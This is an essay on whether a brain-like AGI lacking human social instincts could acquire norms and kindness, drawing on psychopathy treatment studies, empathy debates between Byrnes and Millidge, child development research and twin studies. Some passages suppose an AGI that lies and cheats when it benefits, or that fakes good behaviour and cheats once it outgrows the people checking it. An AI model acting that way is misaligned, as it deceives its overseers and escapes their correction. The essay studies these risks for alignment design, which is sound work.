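People with psychopathy are the usual candidates for real-life amoralists. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) describes psychopathy as a cluster of traits that includes callousness, deceitfulness, superficial charm, a lack of remorse and a failure to form close bonds. If psychopaths understand norms as well as anyone else, then understanding norms is not enough to make someone want to follow them.

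Psychologists have tested this with a task first designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that participants are asked whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to a small group of psychopaths in British secure hospitals. They distinguished poorly between the two kinds of act. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even with permission. One explanation is that people who are unmoved by a victim's distress can't see what makes hitting different from talking out of turn. Another is that the patients condemned everything because they hoped to be released.

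Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) redesigned the task so that condemning everything would not help. They told 109 prisoners how many of the acts most people consider wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick those out. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although IQ and some of the traits that make up those scores did. This is better evidence than Blair's, because the sample was larger and the prisoners had less to gain by pretending. It suggests that many psychopaths can tell which acts other people regard as morally wrong.

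People with psychopathic traits may still have gaps in their moral knowledge. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and asked others whether society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to go with differences in both kinds of answer. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* (2022) points out that much moral knowledge is tacit, so people can't state it as rules, which makes it hard to say how psychopathy affects it. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply by reasoning in words without feeling anything. A well-read machine would presumably do very well on those dilemmas.

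Psychopaths are also an imperfect model of a machine that lacks only social drives. Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, notes in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that they tend to have other problems, such as blunted emotions, reckless risk-taking and difficulty learning from punishment. He concludes that their whole system for learning what is good and bad works poorly, and that weak empathy is one result. It is also hard to establish that their empathy is weak. *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?* reports the philosopher Heidi Maibom's complaint that researchers measure empathy largely by asking people about themselves, and psychopaths are often dishonest. A brain-like AGI would presumably learn from punishment very well, so it might behave much better than a psychopath as long as someone could punish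 it.

### Lessons in empathy

Byrnes thinks that when psychologists try to teach psychopaths to care about others, they mostly teach them to fake it. He cites *The Psychopath Test*, in which Jon Ronson compares one man's talks about empathy to a finishing school for faking it. The best-known evidence comes from a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, where a programme begun in the 1960s tried to teach mentally disordered offenders to feel empathy and responsibility for one another.

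Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, followed up 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme. They compared these men with untreated offenders, most of whom had gone to prison, matched for age, criminal history and the offence that had brought them in. The follow-up averaged more than ten years. The table gives the share of each group that reoffended, as reported by Skeem and colleagues.

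| | Any offence, untreated | Any offence, treated | Violent offence, untreated | Violent offence, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 90% | 87% | 55% | 77% |
| Others | 58% | 44% | 39% | 22% |

Treatment was associated with less violence among offenders who were not psychopaths and more among those who were. This is what we would expect if the programme improved all the men's understanding of people, but only some of them wanted to use it kindly.

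But the programme was a very odd way to teach people. Skeem and colleagues report that patients could not leave, that other patients ran most of it, and that some spent up to two weeks naked together in a sealed room, taking food through tubes in the wall. Staff gave psychopaths LSD and alcohol to break down their defences. Psychopaths were also more likely than other patients to end up in seclusion or in a disciplinary programme, and men who received more of these punishments were more likely to reoffend. Science News' *Rehab for psychopaths* reports that Polaschek, a researcher, thinks the punishments themselves made the psychopaths more hostile. The figures can't settle whether Polaschek is right, because the men were not randomly assigned to treatment and the researchers scored psychopathy from old hospital files.

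Other studies give mixed evidence. Skeem and colleagues describe one of 283 imprisoned sex offenders, in which men who scored high on psychopathy and behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely as the rest of the men to commit another serious offence. This suggests the good behaviour was faked. In another study, of 278 men in English prisons, 86% of those with the most callous and manipulative traits reoffended after courses in anger management and social skills, against 59% of similar men who took no course. But the pattern was much the same for vocational and educational courses, and a vocational course seems unlikely to teach anyone to fake empathy.

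On the other side, a review of 44 studies put the average success rate of all treatments for psychopathy at 62%. Programmes like the one at Penetanguishene had a success rate of 25%, barely above the 20% for no treatment. Some of the studies defined psychopathy loosely. Skeem and colleagues' own study followed 871 psychiatric patients outside the prison system, 72 of them psychopathic. With enough treatment, the psychopathic patients seemed as likely as the others to become less violent. The difficulty may be keeping them in treatment long enough, since Olver's *Treatment of psychopathic offenders* describes such offenders as at high risk of not completing a programme.

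So the old belief that no treatment works on psychopaths is probably wrong. This barely weakens Byrnes's argument, because he accepts that some programmes reduce violence by appealing to a psychopath's own interest in staying out of prison. We can't tell from reoffending rates whether a man has come to care about other people or to care more about avoiding prison.

### Caring by mistake

Millidge thinks that empathy needs no special drive. He argues that an agent experiences only a few of the situations it can imagine, so it has to guess how rewarding the rest would be from their resemblance to those it knows. (He calls the part that guesses a "reward model", and it corresponds roughly to learned valence.) The agent's world-model, meanwhile, will represent "I am in pain" and "Ahmed is in pain" in similar ways, because separate concepts for itself and for everybody else would take at least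 twice the storage and data. Since the reward model gives similar situations similar values, an agent that has learned to dislike its own pain will dislike Ahmed's as well, even if its reward function is entirely selfish.

Millidge finds support for this in animals. Rats become more sensitive to pain when they see another rat receive electric shocks, and they refuse to pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat. People feel more empathy for those who resemble them, and more for apes than for distantly related species, as one would expect if empathy depends on similarity.

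Byrnes objects that the agent would soon learn better. Suppose that its estimate of how good a moment will be is

V = a·s + b·m

where s is 1 if somebody is eating chocolate and m is 1 if the eater is the agent itself. Otherwise they are 0. Eating chocolate brings the agent a reward of 1. If the weights a and b start at zero, and the agent has only ever seen itself eat, then a simple learning rule will raise both equally until each is ½. The agent now values Ahmed's chocolate at ½, which is Millidge's spillover. But when it watches Ahmed eat, it expects ½ and gets 0, so a falls. After enough chocolate on both sides, a settles at 0 and b at 1, and the agent no longer cares whether Ahmed eats.

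In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes argues that adults can keep their own pleasures apart from other people's as easily as they form separate opinions of tofu and feta. The two foods look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be well disposed towards feta until the first bite. He accepts that feelings about one's own pleasures may spill over to other people's in very early childhood, and that the concepts overlap for life, but he doesn't think the overlap continues to motivate people.

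Adult empathy is then hard to explain, since people plainly don't lose all of it. Byrnes still winces when he sees someone take a punch in the stomach. He suggests the brain corrects this kind of error slowly because a false alarm does so little harm. If a flash in the corner of your eye means a blow to the stomach one time in fifty, it is worth tensing every time. The rats are harder to explain this way, because giving up food is a real loss. One commenter on Millidge's essay argued that learning should remove a mistake that harmful, and took its survival as a sign that evolution had added a bias towards empathy. Millidge's reply to Byrnes partly agreed with this view. He thinks people do lose a good deal of empathy with experience, and that where it lasts, the brain may be building on the spillover, rewarding it for a friend and reversing it for an enemy.

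A related argument is that we predict other people by simulating them in our own brains, so simulating someone's misery makes us a little miserable. Another commenter replied that someone who snatches a game from a stronger opponent at the last moment can imagine the loser's dismay quite accurately and still chuckle.

Millidge would predict that an agent with no social drives would feel some concern for people, and more if its experiences resembled theirs. A program in a data centre, with no body to injure, might feel very little. If its reward came from a company's bank balance, it is not obvious which of its own experiences it could confuse with a person's grief. Byrnes would predict that the agent would confuse other people's suffering with its own only briefly, near the start of training. Reading should shorten this period, since every novel would give the agent hundreds of chances to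 notice that a character's suffering had done it no harm. Byrnes's argument is more convincing, at least for a machine that goes on learning, because Millidge's explanation of why empathy lasts requires extra circuitry that somebody would have to design.

### The last component

The writer Kaj Sotala accepts that something extra is needed but thinks it may be small. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), he describes a drive to simulate what another person wants and to feel good at the thought of their getting it. For example, he has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but he is pleased when a friend who collects them finds a new one, because he can picture her pleasure.

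Sotala points out that people need most of this machinery just to get along. Two people carrying a table across a room usually know which end to take without discussing it, because each can predict what the other would agree to. A shopper knows without trying it that other people would object to dancing naked in a grocery store. An AI that follows instructions well must also be good at predicting what people want. Once it can do that, Sotala argues, designers need only add the part that values what people want, so making AI more capable may also provide much of what it needs to be kind.

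Byrnes replied that one could say the same of any good goal. An advanced AI will understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", so designers need only add the part that makes it care, but in both cases that part is the difficult one. For Sotala's drive, designers would have to identify which of the machine's thoughts are simulations of a person's wishes, and decide what it should do about the wishes of someone who is drunk or brainwashed. Sotala answered that his drive probably has a simpler description than most goals and might emerge in a system trained to predict and please people, but he said he did not know what design would produce it. He also has doubts about the idea, because people may simulate one another well because their brains are built alike, and a machine that learned to fulfil one person's preferences might be indifferent to everyone else's.

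Sotala's hypothesis does not predict that an agent without social drives would be kind. One of his examples is a servant who hates his master but has to anticipate the master's every wish to avoid punishment. The servant can simulate his master without having a social drive to be kind to him. Sotala and Byrnes disagree mainly about how hard it would be to give an AGI such drives.

### When good behaviour pays

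In a discussion under Byrnes's essay on empathy, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued for a more economic account of why people treat each other well. In a prosperous society with working laws, he said, hurting people is seldom in anyone's interest, even a psychopath's. Most people learn this, and "stealing will get me into trouble" becomes "stealing is wrong", so they don't attack one another the moment they could get away with it. Barnett thinks these principles depend on the society people live in. Few people now think it wrong to slaughter animals, but he expects most would come to think so if it became illegal and taboo.

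If this is right, an AGI could learn morality from a well-run society without any social instincts. Byrnes replied that many habits are just as reliably beneficial but never become moral. Wearing shoes that fit, using a bookmark, and sleeping on the bed rather than the floor are nearly always good ideas, but nobody thinks it wrong to do otherwise, and people readily drop these habits when circumstances change. Driving a car was illegal and dangerous for Byrnes throughout his childhood, and he started as soon as he was old enough. The habits that become principles are those that affect what other people think of us, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive to notice norms and take pride in following them.

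Barnett then narrowed his claim. He agreed that only some useful habits become principles, and suggested that these are the ones people teach in moral terms. He also proposed a deeper explanation, that people trust those who have principles. You would sooner leave your wallet with someone who thinks theft is wrong than with someone who has calculated that stealing isn't in their interest. This is a plausible reason for evolution to have favoured creatures that turn habits into principles, but it doesn't explain how a machine would do so if its designers had left that tendency out.

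In Barnett's original account, an agent without social drives would acquire real principles if it lived long enough among people who rewarded honesty. Byrnes would expect it to behave like a company. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, he observes that companies cooperate constantly without caring about one another's profits, by relying on contracts, collateral, audited accounts and reputation. Such an agent might therefore be a tolerable trading partner. But these safeguards work only while someone can check on the agent and punish it for cheating, which would become harder to guarantee as it grew more capable than the people checking it.

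### Values made of words

Millidge has also proposed a broader theory, in which human values are mostly concepts that people learn from language and culture. On this account, hunger and cold direct behaviour only while they last. Someone who is fed and warm has few strong rewards to pursue, so they fall back on asking what one *should* do. Their world-model, which has learned what "should" means from other people, supplies an answer, and they can plan directly from it, a little as a language model continues a prompt. The brain may then begin to reward itself for living up to the concept. Liking also spreads between ideas that people often mention together, which would explain why someone who adopts one of a party's policies often adopts the rest, even when the policies are unrelated.

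The theory explains things that a list of innate drives does not, such as why a book can change a person's values, and why people in different cultures will go hungry or fight for such different causes. If the theory is right, a machine that learned from human writing would acquire the same concepts people do, without the appetites that often keep people from acting on them. Millidge hopes the machine could then live by the values people profess, even where people themselves do not. He does not think this would happen automatically, and he regards attaching the machine's motivation to those concepts as the most uncertain step.

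Byrnes disagrees with Millidge about what counts as a basic reward. A well-fed person still wants to impress friends, and Byrnes considers that want as basic as hunger. He thinks the drive is innate, but people act on it in different ways because what impresses their friends depends on culture. If the people we respect thought hopping backwards on one foot was splendid, he says, we would probably think so too. Millidge agreed that social status is rewarding in itself, but thinks it affects behaviour mainly through concepts learned from the surrounding culture. Byrnes said that if he expected AGI to grow out of language models, as Millidge does, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus.

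Millidge and Byrnes would therefore expect different behavior from a well-read agent with no social drives and little else to do. Millidge's theory, taken at its strongest, predicts that the agent would gradually come to behave as its books say one should. Byrnes would expect the word "should" only to help it predict people. Planning directly from a prediction of what a good person would do is close to imitative learning, which a brain-like AGI lacks. The circumstances Millidge describes might also never arise. A machine rewarded for raising a company's bank balance would always have more money to make, so it would never run out of pressing things to do, as a well-fed person can.

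Even a machine with spare time would need some reason to care about being good. Millidge says that words like "good" and "right" usually have a strong positive valence, and that people get a lot of encouragement for living up to them. But encouragement works on children largely because they enjoy praise.

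## How do children come to hold the norms around them as their own?

Enjoying praise cannot fully explain how children behave, because they follow some rules when nobody is there to praise them, and they correct people who break those rules. An internalised norm is a rule that someone follows for its own sake, even when nobody could punish them for breaking it. Developmental psychologists have found what look like early signs of internalised norms in three-year-olds, though they disagree about the mental processes behind this behaviour.

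### Copying the pointless steps

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed a puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and to 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. An experimenter removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole beneath it. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. Poking the stick into the top hole was useless because it only hit a barrier, which participants could see when the box was clear but not when it was opaque. The table shows how often a typical participant's pokes went into the useless hole.

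| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Once the chimpanzees could see that the step was pointless, they mostly skipped it, but the children kept doing it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main study she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary, said she wouldn't be able to see, and left the room. They still copied her, and usually put the bolt and the door back before calling her in.

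Tennie (2010) doubts that the chimpanzees imitated anyone, even with the opaque box. Chimpanzees poke sticks into holes without being taught, so they may have learned only where to poke. This objection doesn't affect the children's results, and other researchers have also found that children over-imitate. Zimmer (2005) reported in a newspaper article that a researcher named Lyons had watched about 100 children and found it very hard to stop them over-imitating. Children in a hurry still did all the extra steps, but faster.

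Over-imitation is somewhat selective. In an earlier study, the demonstrator said "Oops" after a wrong move, and three-year-olds left that move out. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator never said "Oops", and she repeated the whole routine three times before the children had a turn, so they had good reason to think she meant every step. They may have been learning the proper way to open this box, much as they learn the proper way to hold a fork. Or they may have trusted that an adult knew more than they did about how the box worked.

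Over-imitation also varies between societies. In 2010 Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli reported that Bushman children in southern Africa over-imitated much as children in Australia did, but Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett later found that the children of Aka foragers in the Congo Basin over-imitated considerably less than those of their farming neighbours, the Ngandu.

### Telling off the puppet

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) point out that a child who copies an adult may just want to please the adult. That motive does not explain as easily why a child would correct somebody else.

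Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught made-up games to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In one game, "daxing", the player pushed a block across a board into a gutter with a stick. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet named Max said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In a control version, the adult had treated pushing and tipping as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. Three-year-olds protested more when the adult had treated tipping as a mistake, often with remarks like "It does not go like this!" Two-year-olds also protested more in that version, but they mostly gave orders, such as telling Max to take the stick.

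In a further experiment, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game that used ordinary building blocks. Max said either that he was going to play the game or that he would rather build, and then built something with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he was going to play. They seemed to understand that the game's rules apply only to people playing it.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, offers a simpler explanation. She proposes that children protest because they dislike surprises, have learned that copying adults tends to earn approval, and have discovered that words like "no" and "must" make people stop. The building-block experiment doesn't rule this out, because a child who hears Max say he is going to play will be surprised when he builds. To test her explanation, Heyes suggests first rewarding children for doing the opposite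 of what an adult does. If she is right, they should then protest when the puppet copies the adult. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much these protests can reveal about a child's understanding of norms.

Other experiments suggest that young children care about norms but don't always act on them. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021), 104 children aged three and a half chose things for a tea party. An adult or another child then recommended different things, either as the convention or as a personal preference. The children gave up their own choice more often when the recommendation was presented as a convention, even if it came from another child. But children find it easier to tell off a puppet than an adult. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* describes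 46 children aged three to six who watched an adult do something wrong. Only 16 protested openly, although 17 of the other 30 looked uneasy or angry.

Until recently, nearly all the children in such experiments came from middle-class families in Europe and North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, from the cities of Leipzig, Pune and La Plata to rural communities in Kenya, Namibia, Bolivia and Argentina. Half the children learned to sort blocks by shape and half by colour, each from a video that presented the rule as the way to play. Children intervened about three and a half times as often when they watched another child use the other rule as when both had learned the same rule.

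Hai||om children in Namibia intervened most and Leipzig children least. The researchers had expected the Hai||om, who are recently settled hunter-gatherers, to interfere least, because such communities are often egalitarian and might tolerate rule-breaking. Children in the five rural societies mostly gave orders, while city children were about as likely to cite the rule as to give an order. Few players took notice, and only 20 of 188 switched to the observer's rule.

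So the urge to correct other people seems very widespread, and children express it in ways typical of where they live. But by five they have spent years among adults who correct them, so the finding does not show that the urge is innate.

### How a rule becomes one's own

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people are born with a mental system for norms. One part notices signs that a norm exists and works out what it requires. The other part stores the rule, and storing it makes the person want to follow it and to punish anyone who doesn't. Children learn the particular rules from the people around them. On this theory, a child who learns a norm in the usual way also acquires the motive to follow it.

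The philosopher Daniel Kelly's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* contrasts internalised norms with two other kinds of rule. For a driver who loves speed and keeps to 55 miles an hour only where police might ticket her, the limit is an incentivised norm. A scholar of ancient Sparta may know its rules better than most Spartans did and feel no urge to follow any of them. A machine that had only read about people would be in the scholar's position.

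Kelly describes four views of where an internalised norm gets its motivational force:

- It borrows the force from basic emotions, such as anger, disgust and shame.
- It borrows from a wider stock of motives, which might include desires and the urge to imitate.
- It draws on something more elementary than emotions, a general sense of feeling good or bad.
- The norm system has a kind of motivation all its own.

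He does not choose between them. On each view, a norm gets its force from motivational mechanisms that people already have, and a description of the norm does not contain those mechanisms.

Heyes thinks that children can acquire norms without an innate norm system, partly because people of all ages confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and said it wasn't allowed. A mechanism that evolved to pick out real rules ought not to make this mistake so readily. She also cites brain-imaging studies in which learning that other people share one's opinion activates the same reward system as food or money.

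On her account, a Victorian child learns to stand when an adult enters the room because adults smile at her when she does. After many repetitions, standing up feels pleasant in itself, and she no longer needs the smile. As she grows older, she learns through conversation to think about what other people expect. She learns to interpret the vague unease she feels when she stays seated as guilt, which then acts as a punishment even if nobody else punishes her.

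The first step is unlikely to be enough for a learner that keeps learning. If standing up was pleasant only because it used to bring smiles, the pleasure should fade when the smiles stop, much as Byrnes argues that an agent stops valuing other people's chocolate. Habit would slow the fading. Guilt could do more, since it is a new punishment for each violation, but on Heyes's account guilt is an interpretation of a bad feeling that the child already has. She assumes that evolution made people especially sensitive to social rewards. She therefore disagrees with Sripada and Stich about whether there is an innate system for norms, but not about whether some of the motivation is innate.

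*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that general learning mechanisms, in the right social surroundings, can explain why children find approval rewarding. For instance, if the people who feed and warm a baby usually smile while they do it, the baby might come to like smiles. The paper also explains why it would be useful to learn from approval and disapproval. A scolding can teach someone to avoid a poisonous mushroom without the risk of dying from eating it. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the weather or his technique was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can frown at his technique while he is using it.

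This theory is the most encouraging one for anyone who wants to raise a machine without giving it social drives, because the machine would need only to receive its other rewards from people who approved of what it was doing. But approval that gets its value from another reward keeps that value only as long as the two go together. A machine rewarded for a company's bank balance would stop valuing smiles once it could make money without them, whereas adults go on wanting approval from people who have never fed them. The same paper allows for an innate contribution, arguing that evolution probably favoured people who responded to approval because early humans depended heavily on their reputations.

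The philosophers Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, think it is a mistake to look for a single mechanism behind norms. They define a norm as a pattern of similar behavior in a community that people encourage by how they respond to one another. Someone can learn such a norm from instruction, from guessing what others expect, from copying the majority, or from getting jostled for standing still on an escalator. They may follow it out of fear, a wish for company, or convenience. Most skiers, for example, obey the rule against leaving the marked runs because the runs lead to the chairlift and the car park.

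One drawback is that this definition is broad enough to include swarming Mormon crickets, as Westra and Andrews accept. The crickets march in step because each is chasing the one in front while trying not to be eaten by the one behind. But their account is still useful to a designer because it implies that a machine could conform to a great many norms without having internalised any, and that an observer might find it hard to tell.

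### Do children copy because they want to?

Byrnes says people always imitate because they want to. An opposing view is that children absorb much of their culture just by being immersed in it, without any reward. If that were true of norms, a machine might absorb them too.

Newborn babies once seemed the best evidence for copying without reward. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out their tongue, and copied other gestures too. Babies that young have had little chance to learn which of their own movements match the ones they see on a face, so the finding suggested an inborn link between seeing an action and doing it. If brains had such a link, they would learn in a way closer to a language model's imitative learning.

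Other laboratories had trouble repeating the result. In the largest study of its kind, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age on a range of gestures. The babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing other gestures. They did stick out their tongues at adults who stuck out theirs, but also at adults who pulled different faces, which suggests that babies do this when anything interests them. Meltzoff and colleagues objected to the methods and found signs of imitation when they reanalysed the data. A 2021 review of the literature found an effect on average, but its size depended on which research group had done the work. This evidence is too weak to justify believing in an inborn copying mechanism.

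Over-imitation in older children is more reliable, and the children in Horner and Whiten's study copied without an audience, so they probably weren't seeking praise at that moment. They might still have found copying rewarding in itself, either because it had often earned praise before, as Heyes would say, or because of an innate drive to do things as others do. Heyes notes that researchers could test her explanation by rewarding children for copying unusual models, such as younger children or members of another group. If ordinary reward learning is responsible, children should easily learn to copy these models.

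Both explanations are compatible with Byrnes's claim, since an innate drive to copy would be part of the reward function, but they differ over how much a designer would have to build in. Byrnes argues that immersion cannot account for kindness and honesty, because no society is honest only because lying has never occurred to its members. A child can absorb the grammar of her language without noticing any alternative, but she will notice that she could take her brother's biscuit. Immersion may well explain why she thinks of some options and not others, but it doesn't explain why she picks the honest one.

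### What twins and adoptees show about parents

Within any one society, parents have a small measurable influence on how their children turn out as adults. This is surprising if approval plays such a large part in how children adopt norms, because parents supply so much of it.

Twin studies estimate this influence by comparing two kinds of twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, the correlations between twins on some trait are roughly

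r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

Here h² is the share of the variation between people that comes from genes, and c² is the share that comes from the "shared environment", meaning whatever else makes children from one family alike. It follows that c² = 2r(fraternal) − r(identical). If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, c² is zero, and growing up in the same home has not made them more alike.

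The results for adult personality are similar. The home has somewhat more influence on antisocial behaviour, which is closer to the subject of norms. In a 2002 review of 51 twin and adoption studies, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman attributed about 16% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to the shared environment and about 41% to genes.

Adoption studies separate the effects of genes and home more directly. Sarnoff Mednick and colleagues (1984) examined the court records of people adopted in Denmark. Among adopted sons, 13.5% had a criminal conviction when none of their biological or adoptive parents did. The figure was 14.7% when only an adoptive parent had been convicted, 20% when only a biological parent had, and 24.5% when a parent of each kind had.

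Parents have more influence over children than over the adults they become. In a 2005 study by Laura Koenig and colleagues, adult male twins rated how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. The environment the twins shared accounted for 56% of the variation in childhood but only 18% in adulthood. The childhood figure may be higher partly because most parents can get a young child to go to church.

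In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that this is what we should expect if people learn from reward throughout their lives. A child learns whatever her own reward function favours around her parents, then around her friends, and later around her colleagues. Reward functions differ from person to person, partly for genetic reasons. Parents have little control over the process, because they can't see what a child is thinking. They may praise her a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and she may not enjoy the praise. If she finds defiant thoughts rewarding, she may get that reward thousands of times a day, exactly when she has the thought. One reader replied that parents still influence which ways of living a child tries, and that a lifetime may be too short to try the others.

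Culture still has an obvious influence on children. Someone adopted as a baby from Seoul into a Danish family will grow up speaking Danish and following Danish manners. This is compatible with the findings above because c² measures only differences between the families in a study and leaves out anything those families have in common.

Suppose that 95% of people in one country take off their shoes at the front door, and 10% do in another. If we pool equal numbers of people from each, about 72% of the variation in shoe removal is between the countries. A twin study inside either country would miss that variation, because it would examine only why a few people differ from their neighbours. It might well find that the home made no difference, even though those people all learned the local custom by growing up there.

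Children also learn norms from many people besides their parents, just as immigrants' children pick up their schoolmates' accent. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study set in the Congo Basin, notes that differences between societies in how generously children share begin to grow when the children are about 7 to 10. In one experiment it describes, German children aged 6 to 9 shared more when told to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished, so they evidently knew a norm that they didn't always want to follow.

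### What an upbringing has to supply

The anthropologist David Lancy, who has compared accounts of childhood from many societies, argues that parents rarely teach deliberately outside modern schooled societies. Children watch, play at adult work, run errands and take on harder chores as they become able. If he is right, children can acquire norms without a planned curriculum.

How rare teaching looks depends on what counts as teaching. Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette filmed Aka infants and found that adults often taught them in small ways, such as handing them a tool or guiding their hands. Heyes also cites evidence that children in many places receive lessons in sharing and helping from infancy. She adds that adults unintentionally reveal a lot about norms through their tone of voice and remarks about other people. A child who learns this way must already pay attention to people and care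 how they react.

Even children with normal social instincts can do badly if nobody responds to them. In the early 2000s, researchers on the Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 children aged 6 to 31 months living in Romanian institutions, where a few staff on rotating shifts looked after many children. Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the researchers set some up and assigned half the children to it at random. The rest stayed in the usual system, though many later left the institutions as Romanian policy changed.

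The children were assigned at random, so foster parents could not have chosen the healthier ones. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81, against 73 for the others and 109 for local children who had never been in an institution. About half of the fostered children had formed a secure attachment to a caregiver, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. At around twelve, fostered boys were also less callous and unemotional than the other boys, apparently because their caregivers had responded better when they were upset. The researchers found no such benefit for girls, so the result needs repeating.

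These large effects do not contradict the twin studies. In nearly all the homes in those studies, somebody comes when a baby cries, and adoption agencies screen out many of the worst homes. Differences between homes may matter much less once the homes meet some minimum standard.

The opposite experiment is to give a good home to a creature with different instincts. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed, cuddled and scolded the two as similarly as they could. Gua did well at first. She obeyed requests more readily than Donald did and kissed people to make up after a scolding. But she never learned to speak, and Donald, the better mimic, began to imitate her barks for food.

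Later studies suggest that apes are somewhat more capable. Horner and Whiten describe one in which human children and chimpanzees raised by humans both copied new actions more than chimpanzees raised by their mothers did. Researchers dispute whether such an upbringing changes how apes learn, and whether apes have norms of their own. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions*, a review comparing humans with other great apes, finds no sign of group-wide norms in apes and says that they break up fights mainly for their own benefit. Westra and Andrews reply that researchers cannot settle the question until they agree on what counts as a norm.

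Gua was a single chimpanzee, and she differed from Donald in both intellect and motives, so her case can't show which difference held her back. It does show that two infants can be raised in much the same home and learn very different things from it.

### A learner without the innate part

A brain-like AGI with no social instincts, living with a family like the Kelloggs, would see and hear the same things as Donald. It would probably understand the household better than Gua, and eventually better than Donald. On Sripada and Stich's theory, it would lack the system that turns a rule into a motive. On Heyes's theory, smiles would not reward it, so good manners would never become pleasant, and other people's disapproval would not cause the unease that develops into guilt. Westra and Andrews's account allows it more ways to conform, but mainly for convenience, like a skier who sticks to the easiest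 route, or to avoid punishment, like a driver who watches for police.

Heyes's account includes one motive that isn't social. She thinks that people and other animals like what is familiar and find prediction errors unpleasant, which gives them a mild preference for normal behaviour. Designers could build something similar into a machine, but it would conflict with the curiosity the machine probably needs, and it would favour any common custom, whether cruel or kind. The machine could also avoid unpleasant surprises by getting better at predicting rule-breakers, without ever objecting to them.

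A machine's reward function would play the role that genes play in the twin studies. Those studies suggest that designers should worry more about the reward function, and about the society the machine learns from, than about the details of parenting. But they can't be used to estimate how much upbringing could shape a machine, because h² and c² depend on who is in the study. The twins all had human drives, and almost all of them grew up in fairly ordinary homes. Designers could give a machine far more unusual drives and a far more unusual upbringing, and they might be able to reward it for what it was thinking, which no parent can do.

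## What innate rewards would make an upbringing work?

To raise a machine as people raise children, designers would have to give it some of the innate rewards that Donald Kellogg had. They could try, because they write the reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has built a brain-like AGI, that it lies and cheats whenever that benefits it, and that its programmers ask him what code to write instead. He starts from human social instincts, since these at least sometimes produce kind and honest people.

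He doesn't want to copy all human instincts, because they also produce bloodlust and teenage angst, and they have only operated in human bodies that grow up among other humans at human speed. He concentrates on four rewards, which he attributes to a single circuit deep in the brain. Which reward a person gets depends on whether she sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her.

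| | They are not thinking about her | They are thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants them to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants them to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants them to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AGI. Without it, a machine could still stand up to a bully out of concern for the victims. His one hesitation comes from his theory that people read one another's feelings by using their own. A machine with no spite might therefore misread spiteful people. If so, he would include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

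### Sympathy Reward

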